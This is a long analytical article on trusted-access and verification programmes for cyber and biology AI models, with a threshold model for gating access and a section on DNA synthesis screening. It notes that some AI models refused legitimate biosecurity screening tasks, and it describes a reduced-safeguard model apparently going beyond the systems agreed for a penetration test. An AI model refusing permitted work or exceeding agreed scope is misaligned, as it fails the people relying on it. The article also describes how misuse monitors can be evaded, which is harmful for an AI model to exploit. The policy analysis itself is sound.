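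When a user registers a security key, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI verifies to check that the key is suitable. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI first gave existing members a deadline of September 1 and later gave October 1. Organisations go through a separate process. From December 15, Anthropic's Defense Access will also require a phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the codes that let a program use an account.

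A model can still cause harm when its user has been verified. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and also from misalignment, in which a model may do harmful things its user never wanted. An honest penetration tester could give such a model a narrow task and find that it has gone beyond the systems agreed for testing. OpenAI therefore urges members to run the models in isolated environments and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them.

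### Access for biologists

Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply to members of its Cyber Verification Program at every tier, so a biology researcher blocked by Fable 5's filters needs the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to life scientists it has vetted through this programme. According to press reports, it grants access either to a team for a year or for a single high-risk project for six months.

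Misuse can be easier to spot when access is granted for one project than under a general licence, provided that someone compares the requests with the declared purpose. If a laboratory has permission to study how one virus enters cells, questions about making a different virus spread through the air should stand out. The six-month limit also forces a new review if the staff or aims have changed. But research often produces unexpected results, and a scientist who follows one may have to stop and apply again.

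Scientists who don't do restricted work gain little from the programme. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent on a set of scientific research tasks, while Fable 5.2, its public counterpart, scored 74.6 percent. For designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common step in drug development, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 but gives no score for Fable 5.2. Verification therefore mainly benefits people such as protein designers, who lose most from the public block.

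OpenAI offers biologists several routes to access, all through institutions. One is *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form with a contract attached, through which vetted organisations can use OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology. The applicant must show that the research fits the institution's mission. The contract limits the organisation to the activities in its approved application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

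Much of the contract concerns insiders. It refers to channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. It must also cover claims against OpenAI that arise from use of the organisation's credentials in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to do so. A university therefore has a financial reason to watch its own staff. That helps because OpenAI sees only the conversation and can't observe what happens in the laboratory, as the university can.

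A second route, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before letting its models give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. The models still won't help with weapons. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

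The third route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. On its *Request access* form, OpenAI restricts this research preview to eligible institutions and first asks whether they do legitimate scientific research. They also need a business or enterprise agreement, although *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for laboratories at US universities. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and calls trusted access its "primary safeguard". An impostor who passes that check will therefore face much weaker restrictions than one who gets into a programme that keeps its weapons filters on.

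OpenAI does not accept individual applicants through any of its biology routes, whereas both companies admit individual security researchers to their lower tiers. The difference makes some sense, because an independent programmer can find and report valuable flaws from home, while most biological work with dangerous organisms takes place in institutions that already have safety committees and controlled laboratories. But the rule also excludes retired virologists and computational biologists who are between jobs.

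### Proposals for matching access to credentials

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to check users of biological AI tools, the specialised models that predict or design proteins. It argues that content filters work poorly for these tools. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter that compares designs with known dangers can miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them. The paper's three-tier framework borrows from the rules banks use against money laundering and puts more weight on verifying and monitoring users. In the first tier, research institutions vouch for their scientists.

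If research institutions vouch for their scientists, an AI company doesn't have to investigate each one itself. A department head also knows far more about a colleague than the company can learn from a passport and a web form. But an institution has reasons to be lenient, because refusing to vouch for someone delays its own research and a mistaken approval may never come to light. The company would also have to decide which institutions to trust, and a scientist at a little-known university could end up with less access than an equally honest one at Harvard.

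*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes keeping the content filter but using it to sort content into categories, with a credential required for each sensitive category. A question about a pathogen would go through if the user had shown the right qualification. The filter only has to recognise the subject, which is much easier than guessing from the text whether the user means harm. Whoever issues the credential makes that harder judgment instead.

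Wybitul estimates that gating all questions about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries, most of them presumably harmless. A student with one question about cholera might give up when asked for a credential, while a microbiologist who asks such questions often could verify once and then work normally. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of the burden unless one also knows how many of the affected users can get the credential, and how quickly.

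The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological risks, published a managed-access framework for biological AI tools in January 2026. It too uses tiers, which give developers options between releasing a tool to everyone and withholding it entirely. Tiers suit this field because one tool may help improve an industrial enzyme while another may help design a virus. But a developer can enforce tiers only while it controls the tool, so they would not work for an open-weight model such as Evo 2.

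### What the checks can and cannot establish

An identity check shows that a real person with a particular name is probably behind an account. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new email address, and it gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. Some would-be attackers will go elsewhere for that reason alone. But an identity check can't show what a person intends to do, and a search of criminal records won't flag someone planning a first crime.

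In cybersecurity, the most important fact is often whether the target's owner has given permission. A firm may have a contract to test one bank but not another. Anthropic or OpenAI can verify the firm, but permission depends on the job. Both companies require users to have permission, although neither can easily confirm it when a request arrives.

Hardware keys protect well against stolen passwords, but they are less useful once the real user has logged in, because malicious software on the same computer may be able to act through the open session. Anthropic addresses that risk by requiring managed devices with malware protection for Specialized Access. Short-lived API keys limit the damage from theft, since a thief can use a key that expires within seven days for a week at most.

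A front organisation is harder to screen out because it can produce genuine documents. The US Justice Department said in 2018 that FIN7, a criminal group that stole millions of payment card numbers, had used a company named Combi Security to recruit hackers. Combi advertised penetration testing, and its website listed several of the group's victims as clients. Anthropic requires a year-old registration, certified testers and evidence of recent work, which would make such a scheme slower and more expensive. A patient criminal group could still meet these requirements, and a state intelligence service could do so easily. The single CVE credit that Anthropic accepts from an established firm may be easier to get, because an attacker can report one flaw and keep others secret.

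Insiders can pass every check without lying. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish this. If the FBI was right, an institution would have vouched for Ivins, and any scheme based on affiliation would have admitted him. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could misuse their access, and monitoring may catch some who do. Defense Access has no default user limit, but it also unlocks less.

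The companies' descriptions of these programmes don't show how often the checks fail. In them, Anthropic and OpenAI explain the requirements in detail but don't say how many people have applied, how many they have turned down or how many verified users they have caught misusing the access. Approval counts alone wouldn't be enough to estimate error rates, because a rejected applicant may be an impostor or an honest researcher with poor paperwork. A company would have to investigate a sample of both rejected and approved applicants.

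OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from an undisclosed number of individual Daybreak Blue accounts. The mistake became known because OpenAI had to write to the affected users. It apologised and called the fault its own error. The users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

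## Calculating when to withhold, gate or open

Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks work. But they can calculate how good a check would have to be to do better than serving everyone or serving nobody. The calculation needs only a few quantities, though some are very hard to estimate.

### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain. Someone first acquires the capabilities for an attack, which usually include more than AI, such as chemicals for making a poison. The misuse then causes harm, and the authorities can punish the attacker afterwards. Withholding and gating act at the first stage. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, when there is more evidence of what a person is doing. For example, an email provider can see that one account has sent the same urgent message to 5,000 strangers,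 while an AI company may see only a request for a polite email about an invoice.

Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a capability makes most sense when later measures don't work well enough, the possible harm is large, and the restriction leaves most legitimate use unaffected. The 2025 journal version, with Moritz von Knebel as third author, keeps these conditions. One of their examples is MegaSyn, a drug discovery program. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting so that the program rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Protecting a population against an unknown poison is hard, so this case favours restricting the capability. Phishing emails look much like ordinary marketing, and for these Anderljung and Hazell expect more from better filters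 on the recipient's side than from restriction.

The 2023 paper uses two ratios to compare gains and losses. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio, according to the paper's formula, is the percentage by which a restriction reduces the harm divided by the percentage by which it reduces the benefit. The paper's verbal definition inverts this fraction, which must be a slip, because the paper treats a high ratio as a good sign. A filter that prevents 80 percent of the harm and 10 percent of the benefit scores 8 by the formula but one-eighth by the verbal definition.

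Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented for each dollar of benefit lost. If misuse does half as much harm as legitimate use does good, the value ratio is 0.5. The filter in the example then prevents $4 of harm for every $1 of benefit it destroys, so it is worth having unless it is expensive to run.

This test compares one restriction with no restriction. A gate could pass it easily and still be worse than withholding, so a developer who can withhold, gate or open has to compare all three.

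### Comparing three policies

Suppose a classifier flags users who ask for a dangerous capability. Everyone else carries on as before, so the choice of policy affects only the flagged group, which contains L legitimate users and M malicious ones. The developer can serve all of them (opening), none of them (withholding) or those who pass a user check (gating). The result depends on five more quantities:

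- **a** is the share of legitimate users who pass the check.
- **m** is the share of malicious users who pass it.
- **V** is the value of a year's access to a legitimate user.
- **c** is the cost of checking one user, including the user's time.
- **h** is the harm expected in a year from each malicious user who gets access.

Opening is worth LV − Mh, the benefit to legitimate users minus the harm from malicious ones. Withholding is worth zero, since nobody in the group gains or does harm. Gating is worth L(aV − c) − Mmh, ignoring the cost of checking the few malicious users. Comparing these values gives two conditions.

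Gating is better than opening when the harm the check prevents exceeds the value lost by the honest people it turns away plus the cost of checking everyone, or **M(1 − m)h > L[(1 − a)V + c]**.

Gating is better than withholding when **L(aV − c) > Mmh**. The benefit to honest people who pass the checks, minus the cost of the checks, must exceed the harm done by attackers who also pass.

The first condition sets a floor for h and the second a ceiling. Below the floor, attackers do too little damage to justify the cost of a check. Above the ceiling, even the few attackers who pass do too much damage to justify letting anyone in. The floor lies below the ceiling only if **a − m > c/V**. If access is worth $1,000 and the check costs $100, the pass rate must be more than 10 percentage points higher for honest applicants than for attackers. No level of harm would justify a check that passes 90 percent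 of both groups.

Doctors face the same choice when they can do nothing, treat a patient at once, or run a test and treat only if it is positive. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the two thresholds for that decision. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* dates their model to 1980. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) give the equations in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. If the check is free, the equations match the conditions above, with a malicious user in place of a patient who has the disease and refusal in place of treatment. De Rooij and colleagues add that a costly or harmful test may not be worth running even when the probability of disease lies between the thresholds.

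### A worked example

Suppose an AI service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 95 percent of the malicious users (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of the legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 95 malicious users and almost 100,000 legitimate ones. Because the base rate of malicious users is so low, only about 0.1 percent of the flagged users are malicious.

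A user check could be added that passes 90 percent of honest users and 10 percent of attackers. It would turn away about 10,000 honest people and stop 85 or 86 attackers, which is about 117 honest people turned away for each attacker stopped. If the check costs nothing and access is worth $1,000 a year to an honest user, gating beats opening only if an attacker would do more than about $117,000 of harm.

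About 90,000 honest users pass the check and gain $90 million in total. On average, 9.5 attackers also pass. Gating is therefore better than withholding if the expected harm per attacker who passes is below about $9.5 million.

A developer that couldn't tell users apart would face what *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls an all-or-nothing choice. It should switch from opening to withholding when the harm per attacker reaches about $1.05 million. At that point the benefits of opening equal the harms, so opening and withholding both have a net value of zero, while gating is worth $80 million a year.

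The five attackers the classifier missed get access under all three policies, including withholding. Stopping them would require improving the classifier or withholding the whole model.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gating beats opening above this harm per attacker | Withholding beats gating above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $117,000 | $9.5 million |
| Check passes 50% of attackers | $211,000 | $1.9 million |
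| Check passes 1% of attackers | $106,000 | $95 million |
| Check passes only 50% of honest users | $585,000 | $5.3 million |
| Check costs $100 per user | $234,000 | $8.4 million |
| Check costs $500 per user | $702,000 | $4.2 million |
| 10 attackers among the 10 million users | $1.2 million | $95 million |
| 1,000 attackers among the 10 million users | $12,000 | $950,000 |
| Classifier flags 0.1% of honest users | $12,000 | $950,000 |

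Making the check harder for attackers to pass mostly raises the ceiling. It hardly affects the floor, because the original check already stopped most attackers. Cutting the cost of the check matters more at the floor, where a $100 charge doubles the harm needed to justify a gate. For occasional users, the cost can easily exceed the value of access, and those who give up for that reason count in this calculation among the honest users whom the check turns away.

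Changing the number of attackers moves both thresholds by the same factor. In the starting case the ceiling is 81 times the floor, whether there are 10 attackers or 1,000. When the check is free, this ratio depends only on a and m. A better check therefore widens the range where gating is best, while having fewer attackers moves the whole range up.

A more precise classifier can strengthen the case for withholding. If each attacker would do $2 million of harm, gating is best in the starting case. If the classifier flags only a tenth as many honest people, withholding becomes best because it hurts few of them. However, the people still flagged may be those who lose the most from being blocked. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block, it restored answers for students but not for virologists. If access is worth ten times as much to the remaining group, the thresholds return to their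 starting values.

### Attackers who differ, adapt or go elsewhere

The example treats all attackers as alike, but the most dangerous ones are probably the best at passing checks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) assumes that about 1 percent of low-skilled attackers could get into a trusted-access programme for hacking tools, but that nearly all state-backed ones could, because they can pose as legitimate users. These figures are guesses, as the authors acknowledge, but the pattern is plausible because a teenager who wants to steal gaming accounts is unlikely to have a registered company and a recent client contract.

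This can reverse the result. Suppose that 85 of the 95 flagged attackers are amateurs who would each do $50,000 of harm, and that 1 percent of them pass the check. The other ten are professionals who would each do $12 million of harm, and 90 percent of them pass. The average attacker still has about a 10 percent chance of passing and would do about $1.3 million of harm, well below the $9.5 million ceiling. But the nine professionals who pass would do $108 million of harm, more than the $90 million that honest users gain, so withholding is better. The m in the formula should therefore be the share of harm that gets past the check (87 percent here) rather than the share of attackers who do.

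One remedy is to ask for more evidence as the capability becomes more dangerous, which Anthropic and OpenAI do with their tiers. Another is to keep monitoring people after admitting them. If monitoring halves the harm an admitted attacker can do, the ceiling doubles.

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a post about how an AI company could serve a model with dangerous biological knowledge, shows why even weak monitoring might help. Suppose that building a biological weapon takes 100 requests and that a monitor has a 5 percent chance of catching each one. The attacker has a 99.4 percent chance of being caught before finishing. The post assumes that the company can afford to have people review 0.1 percent of all requests, so the company can set the monitor to flag that share.

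That calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected. An attacker who finds a wording that the monitor always misses can use it 100 times at no extra risk, and a model that can give most of the help in one answer leaves little time to catch anyone. False alarms also add up for honest users, so a biologist who makes 1,000 legitimate requests has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once. In the post's scheme, a human expert reviews flagged requests before anyone loses access, so the biologist mainly loses privacy.

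The post also considers the objection that if 200 people each try to build a weapon, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one escapes detection. It proposes shutting down the service or tightening the monitoring once more than three FBI investigations into such attempts are open. That would work only if the company detects the first few attempts and the FBI investigates before someone succeeds. The post accepts a higher error rate for hacking. It suggests that to keep damage under $100 million, the company might only need to stop misuse before it reaches 100,000 requests, while in biology a few hundred could be too many.

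Rejected attackers can also try again. If each application has an independent 10 percent chance of success, someone who applies five times has a 41 percent chance of getting in, which lowers the ceiling in the example from $9.5 million to $2.3 million. Under Anthropic's seven-day rule, five applications to its cybersecurity programme would take about a month. Honest people can reapply too, but a researcher without an employer will fail the same test every time.

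Finally, h should include only the harm that access adds. If an attacker could get equally good help from another model, refusing them prevents nothing. The evidence on how often people switch to another source, called displacement, comes mainly from older controls, such as those on explosive chemicals. In the example, suppose each attacker would do $500,000 of harm but 80 percent of those refused find an equal substitute. Only $100,000 per attacker then counts, which is below the floor, so the developer should open access.

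The same adjustment applies to V. When Fable 5 passes a user to a slightly weaker model, the user loses only the difference between the two models. But V should also include benefits to other people. When a defender finds a flaw in Chrome, everyone who uses the browser gains. This is why *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that developers block requests for exploits from most users but answer authorised defenders.

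### Estimating the harm

Nobody knows how many malicious users an AI service has, but a developer may not need a precise figure. If each attacker in the example would do $1 million of harm, gating is the best policy when there are between about 11 and 900 flagged attackers. A developer could investigate a random sample of flagged users to learn whether the number is likely to fall in that range, but a sample large enough to find such rare attackers would be expensive to investigate.

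The harm is easier to estimate for hacking than for biology because cybercrime has a long record. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and estimate how much more harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. Their central estimate is $67.9 billion a year, which falls to $0.32 billion if only trusted users have access.

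The second figure depends almost entirely on assumptions about how well the checks work, and Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing programme performs that well. They are more confident that public access would add over $1 billion of harm a year. However, they leave out AI's benefits to defenders, and about 73 percent of the harm they estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they believe defenders already use AI well. If defenders offset three-quarters of the harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

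Where records are missing, researchers can collect estimates from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a structured procedure in which each expert gives a best guess and a range, and experienced forecasters then question the reasoning. This shows where experts disagree, but it can't replace data. Anterola and colleagues decline to set a numerical limit for biology because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to check the estimates against.

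Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers an AI system that enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. His figures imply only about one attack every twenty years.

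Using that sum in the calculation above leaves very little room for error. Suppose all the added risk came from one developer's flagged users, including 100,000 honest people to whom access was worth $1,000 each. Gating would then beat withholding only if less than 0.09 percent of the harm got past the check. If access were worth $100,000 to each of them, as it might be to drug researchers, the limit would be 9 percent. The choice in biology therefore depends heavily on the value of the lost research, which Righetti's risk estimate leaves out and developers rarely try to measure.

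Righetti's range for total expected deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The top of that range is about 250 times the bottom, while in the worked example gating is best over a range of harm whose top is only 81 times its bottom. So even with a decent check, someone who accepted Righetti's whole range couldn't be sure which of the three policies was right.

Other experts' estimates are similar in size. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 top general forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With closed models, protection against jailbreaks, and mandatory screening of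 DNA orders and customers, the higher figure fell to 0.4 percent. These measures would remove roughly nine-tenths of the added risk, about the same share as in the worked example, though the experts were judging several measures together and none had seen the full package in operation.

### Catastrophic harm and expected value

All these calculations use expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. By this measure, a 1 percent chance of a million deaths is as bad as 10,000 certain deaths. Expected value works well for credit card fraud, where there are so many cases that actual losses stay close to the average. But in Righetti's model, most years pass without an engineered epidemic, and one that took off could kill anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million people, so no year's death toll would be close to the average.

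The case for precaution starts from this difference. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that uncertainty about the danger isn't reassuring when the worst outcome is so large and AI is improving so quickly. Some mistakes are also easier for a developer to correct than others. Anthropic took two months to narrow its biology block after finding that it caught too much, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. On this view, a developer should withhold a capability until it has good evidence that a gate would work, even if its best estimate slightly favours gating.

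A developer could put this into the calculation in at least two ways. It could give catastrophic deaths extra weight. Counting them ten times as heavily would divide both thresholds by ten, so in the example withholding would be the better choice above $950,000 per attacker instead of $9.5 million. Or it could set a limit on risk that no benefit can override. Anterola and colleagues take this approach for hacking. They use a reference point of $1 billion a year, borrowed from a California law that applies to single incidents, and calculate that safeguards would have to cut the harm to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. Their calculation doesn't include the value of legitimate use.

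Critics reply that withholding can also contribute to catastrophe. A virologist who is refused help might otherwise have developed a vaccine in time. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* itself warns that blanket or permanent restrictions could concentrate power and leave society less resilient, and it favours giving defenders access first. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that restrictions mainly buy time before others have the same capability, which society should use to build defences. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes the dispute as it stood before today's chatbots, when some researchers wanted to hold back AI results that could help attackers and others wanted to publish them so that defenders could prepare.

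Precaution also needs some limit, because almost any technology could conceivably lead to disaster. A developer who blocked everything that could conceivably lead to mass death would have to block most of biology, as Anthropic briefly did. This argument is convincing against permanent withholding, but weaker against blocking the most dangerous virology for a few months, with older models still available, while the developer tests a way to screen specialists. Such a block does relatively little harm, and it avoids relying on an untested estimate of m when a mistake could do enormous harm. For most hacking, where losses are smaller and more frequent, the ordinary calculation is a better guide.

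Even people who accept expected value in principle may not follow it. de Rooij and colleagues describe a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda who said they would start treating a patient for tuberculosis at a 52.5 percent probability of disease. Based on the workers' own estimates of the harms, the right threshold was 2.8 percent, or 11.9 percent after allowing for cost and regret. Clinicians seem to mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than one caused by failing to treat. AI developers may have a similar aversion to actively causing harm, but in their case the act that could cause harm is answering a request, so the aversion would lead them to refuse too often.

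## DNA synthesis: screening the order and the customer

Laboratories buy DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer submits. Most of it goes into vaccine research, diagnostic tests and everyday experiments, but a customer could also order the genes of a dangerous virus without handling a sample. When researchers first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, in 2002, each letter of the sequence cost more than $10. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026), the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

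DNA companies respond by gating. They fill most orders without question but hold back dangerous sequences until the customer shows a legitimate need for them. This regime is the closest of the four older ones to what AI companies now do, and researchers have measured its errors in some detail.

### From order to delivery

Suppose a university laboratory is developing a flu vaccine and asks a DNA synthesis company for a gene from the 1918 pandemic strain. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes the usual screening steps. The company verifies the laboratory's identity and basic legitimacy when it opens an account, and checks the shipping and payment details when an order arrives. Software then compares the sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins.

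The software makes this comparison for both the DNA and the protein it encodes, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. DNA specifies the amino acids that make up a protein, and many different sequences specify the same protein, so a customer could change many letters of the DNA without changing the product. US guidance has traditionally used a "best match" rule, which flags a sequence if its closest match is to a regulated organism or toxin and no unregulated one matches equally well.

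An expert looks at what the software flags and decides whether the match matters. If it does, the company investigates the customer more closely. It may look for the customer's publications on the same virus, ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval, or call the university's biosafety office. It then ships or refuses the order, and it can report a suspicious customer to the authorities, usually the FBI in the US. The flu laboratory would probably get its gene after some delay.

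Many of the largest companies follow a protocol written by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members commit to screening both sequences and customers. For years, the protocol and the US guidance concentrated on pieces of at least 200 letters. Shorter pieces are harder to join into a working gene and produce more false matches, because a short sequence is more likely to turn up in a harmless organism too.

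### Why a match is usually innocent

A dangerous bacterium shares many of its genes with harmless relatives, since both need to copy their DNA and digest sugar. Biologists also use some pieces of viruses as standard laboratory tools, such as a stretch of cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, that switches on other genes. Most people who order a gene that helps a virus cause disease are studying that disease.

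Baum and colleagues measured how common each kind of match is. They built SecureDNA, a free screening system that looks for short stretches found only in controlled organisms, or in altered versions that would probably still work. They ran it on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the US, Europe and China had made for customers.

| What the system found | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match | 96% |
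| Match that also occurs in unregulated organisms | 2.6% |
| Common laboratory tool | 0.45% |
| Unregulated virus that can infect humans | 0.455% |
| Harmless gene from a regulated microbe | 0.133% |
| Sequence the system would refuse without proof of authorisation | 0.272% |

The last group contained 30 sequences that the system misidentified, about one in 5,000 of those tested. They came from relatives of controlled viruses, or from deliberately mutated ones, that were missing from the public database the system relies on. Baum and colleagues report no false negatives among the controlled sequences in the set. That is encouraging, but these were ordinary commercial orders, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle a customer trying to disguise a controlled sequence.

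The rate of one in 5,000 includes only mistakes about biology. The companies had already made all this DNA, presumably for legitimate customers, so if the system refused every sequence in the last row, nearly all of those refusals would be false positives. The rate would then be 0.272 percent, about 14 times as high. Anthropic's error rates for its biology classifier leave out legitimate requests in the same way.

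Better software can't prevent most of these refusals, because in 93 percent of them the system had correctly identified the sequence. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist could submit the same flu gene. Telling them apart requires information about the customer, such as whether the university exists, whether the scientist works there and whether its biosafety office has approved the project.

The first US guidance, drawn up in 2010, paid more attention to the DNA sequence being ordered than to the customer. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. The group had more expertise on the first question and did much less on the second.

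### The cost of checking customers

Checking a customer is much more expensive than checking a sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of £0.10 per gene-length order for sequence screening and £0.95 for customer screening. For an order flagged by the software, the estimates are £0.53 and £73. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that when the US government consulted on its later guidance, many respondents named manual review of false positives as the greatest cost of screening.

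This is the main argument for screening in two stages. As in the earlier calculation, a cheap test picks out a small group, and only that group goes through the expensive one. This works only if the first stage is precise. If DNA companies investigated the customer whenever an order had any match, they would do so for about 4 percent of orders instead of 0.27 percent.

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could make customer screening cheaper. They assembled profiles of 41 real researchers, gave each a simulated order for a dangerous sequence, and had language models and two human experts check, among other things, whether the customer worked at the stated institution, whether the email address belonged to it, and whether the customer or the institution appeared on a sanctions list. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, was right 90.2 percent of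 the time, compared with 89 percent for the humans. Using the model cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, including a human's review of its report.

Both got about one check in ten wrong, even with honest customers. The study tested individual checks but not the final decision to ship or refuse an order. In a small extra test, eight of the ten AI set-ups accepted a fake company whose name and web address imitated those of a real Belgian firm. The researchers had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused to do the screening, citing biosecurity concerns, even though screening is meant to prevent biological misuse.

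Another way to save money is to avoid repeating the check. Some respondents to the 2010 guidance suggested a list of approved customers. The government decided this was impractical because companies would have to share their customer lists and the approved list would need updating too often, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026).

SecureDNA gives that job to the customer's institution. A biosafety officer signs a digital certificate listing the organisms a laboratory may work with. Members of the laboratory can then order those sequences by proving their identity with a hardware key or a one-time code, and the DNA can go only to the laboratory's registered address. Each of these orders triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. *Know Your Scientist* proposes that institutions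 vouch for users of biological AI tools in a similar way. Adding automatic notices to that proposal would be useful, because a colleague might spot a request that made no sense for the laboratory's work.

### The rules in late 2026

In the US, screening began as a voluntary practice. The government issued its first guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The White House science office's (OSTP) *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made screening a condition of federal research money. Scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy only from companies that followed the framework, and the companies vouched for their own compliance. Companies were at first to screen sequences of 200 letters, and this length was due to drop to 50 in October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement came 15 months late.

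The White House finally issued its new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises it. The policy takes effect in stages and applies fully from October 2027. People who receive federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems, including by trying to get past them.

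A recipient that commits a violation can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, much as OpenAI's biology contract does.

The policy does not apply to buyers without federal funding, whether companies, private laboratories or individuals, so a supplier that serves only such customers can still ship without screening anyone. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

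In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which would require DNA companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. A related bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. NTI wants Congress to merge the two into one bill that covers every supplier selling to US or foreign customers, and to pass it early in the next session.

The UK's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to assess whether customers have a legitimate need, a procedure the Commission compares to know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The Act was still a draft in July 2026, and according to Acelas and colleagues, no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA companies to screen their customers at that time. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules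 could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling in the US.

### How well the software recognises danger

The screening tools perform well on clear cases. NIST put together a test set based on current recommendations and sent it, without the answers, to the developers of several tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly. When one tool disagreed with the rest, it often used a different definition of a dangerous sequence.

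The definition of a sequence of concern matters more in harder cases. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a comparison of four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences, which included controlled pathogens and toxins as well as their uncontrolled relatives. The four agreed on just over 80 percent. Some of the disagreements arose from the lack of a common standard rather than from errors. Experts had not settled, for example, whether a minor gene from a dangerous bacterium should count. The researchers then worked with others in the field to write a standard definition. AI developers face a similar problem when they decide which questions a filter should block.

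All these tools rely on resemblance to something already known, and AI has made that approach less reliable. Protein design programs can change a protein's sequence considerably while keeping roughly the same shape and perhaps the same function. In 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Developers updated their tools, which then caught far more but still missed some.

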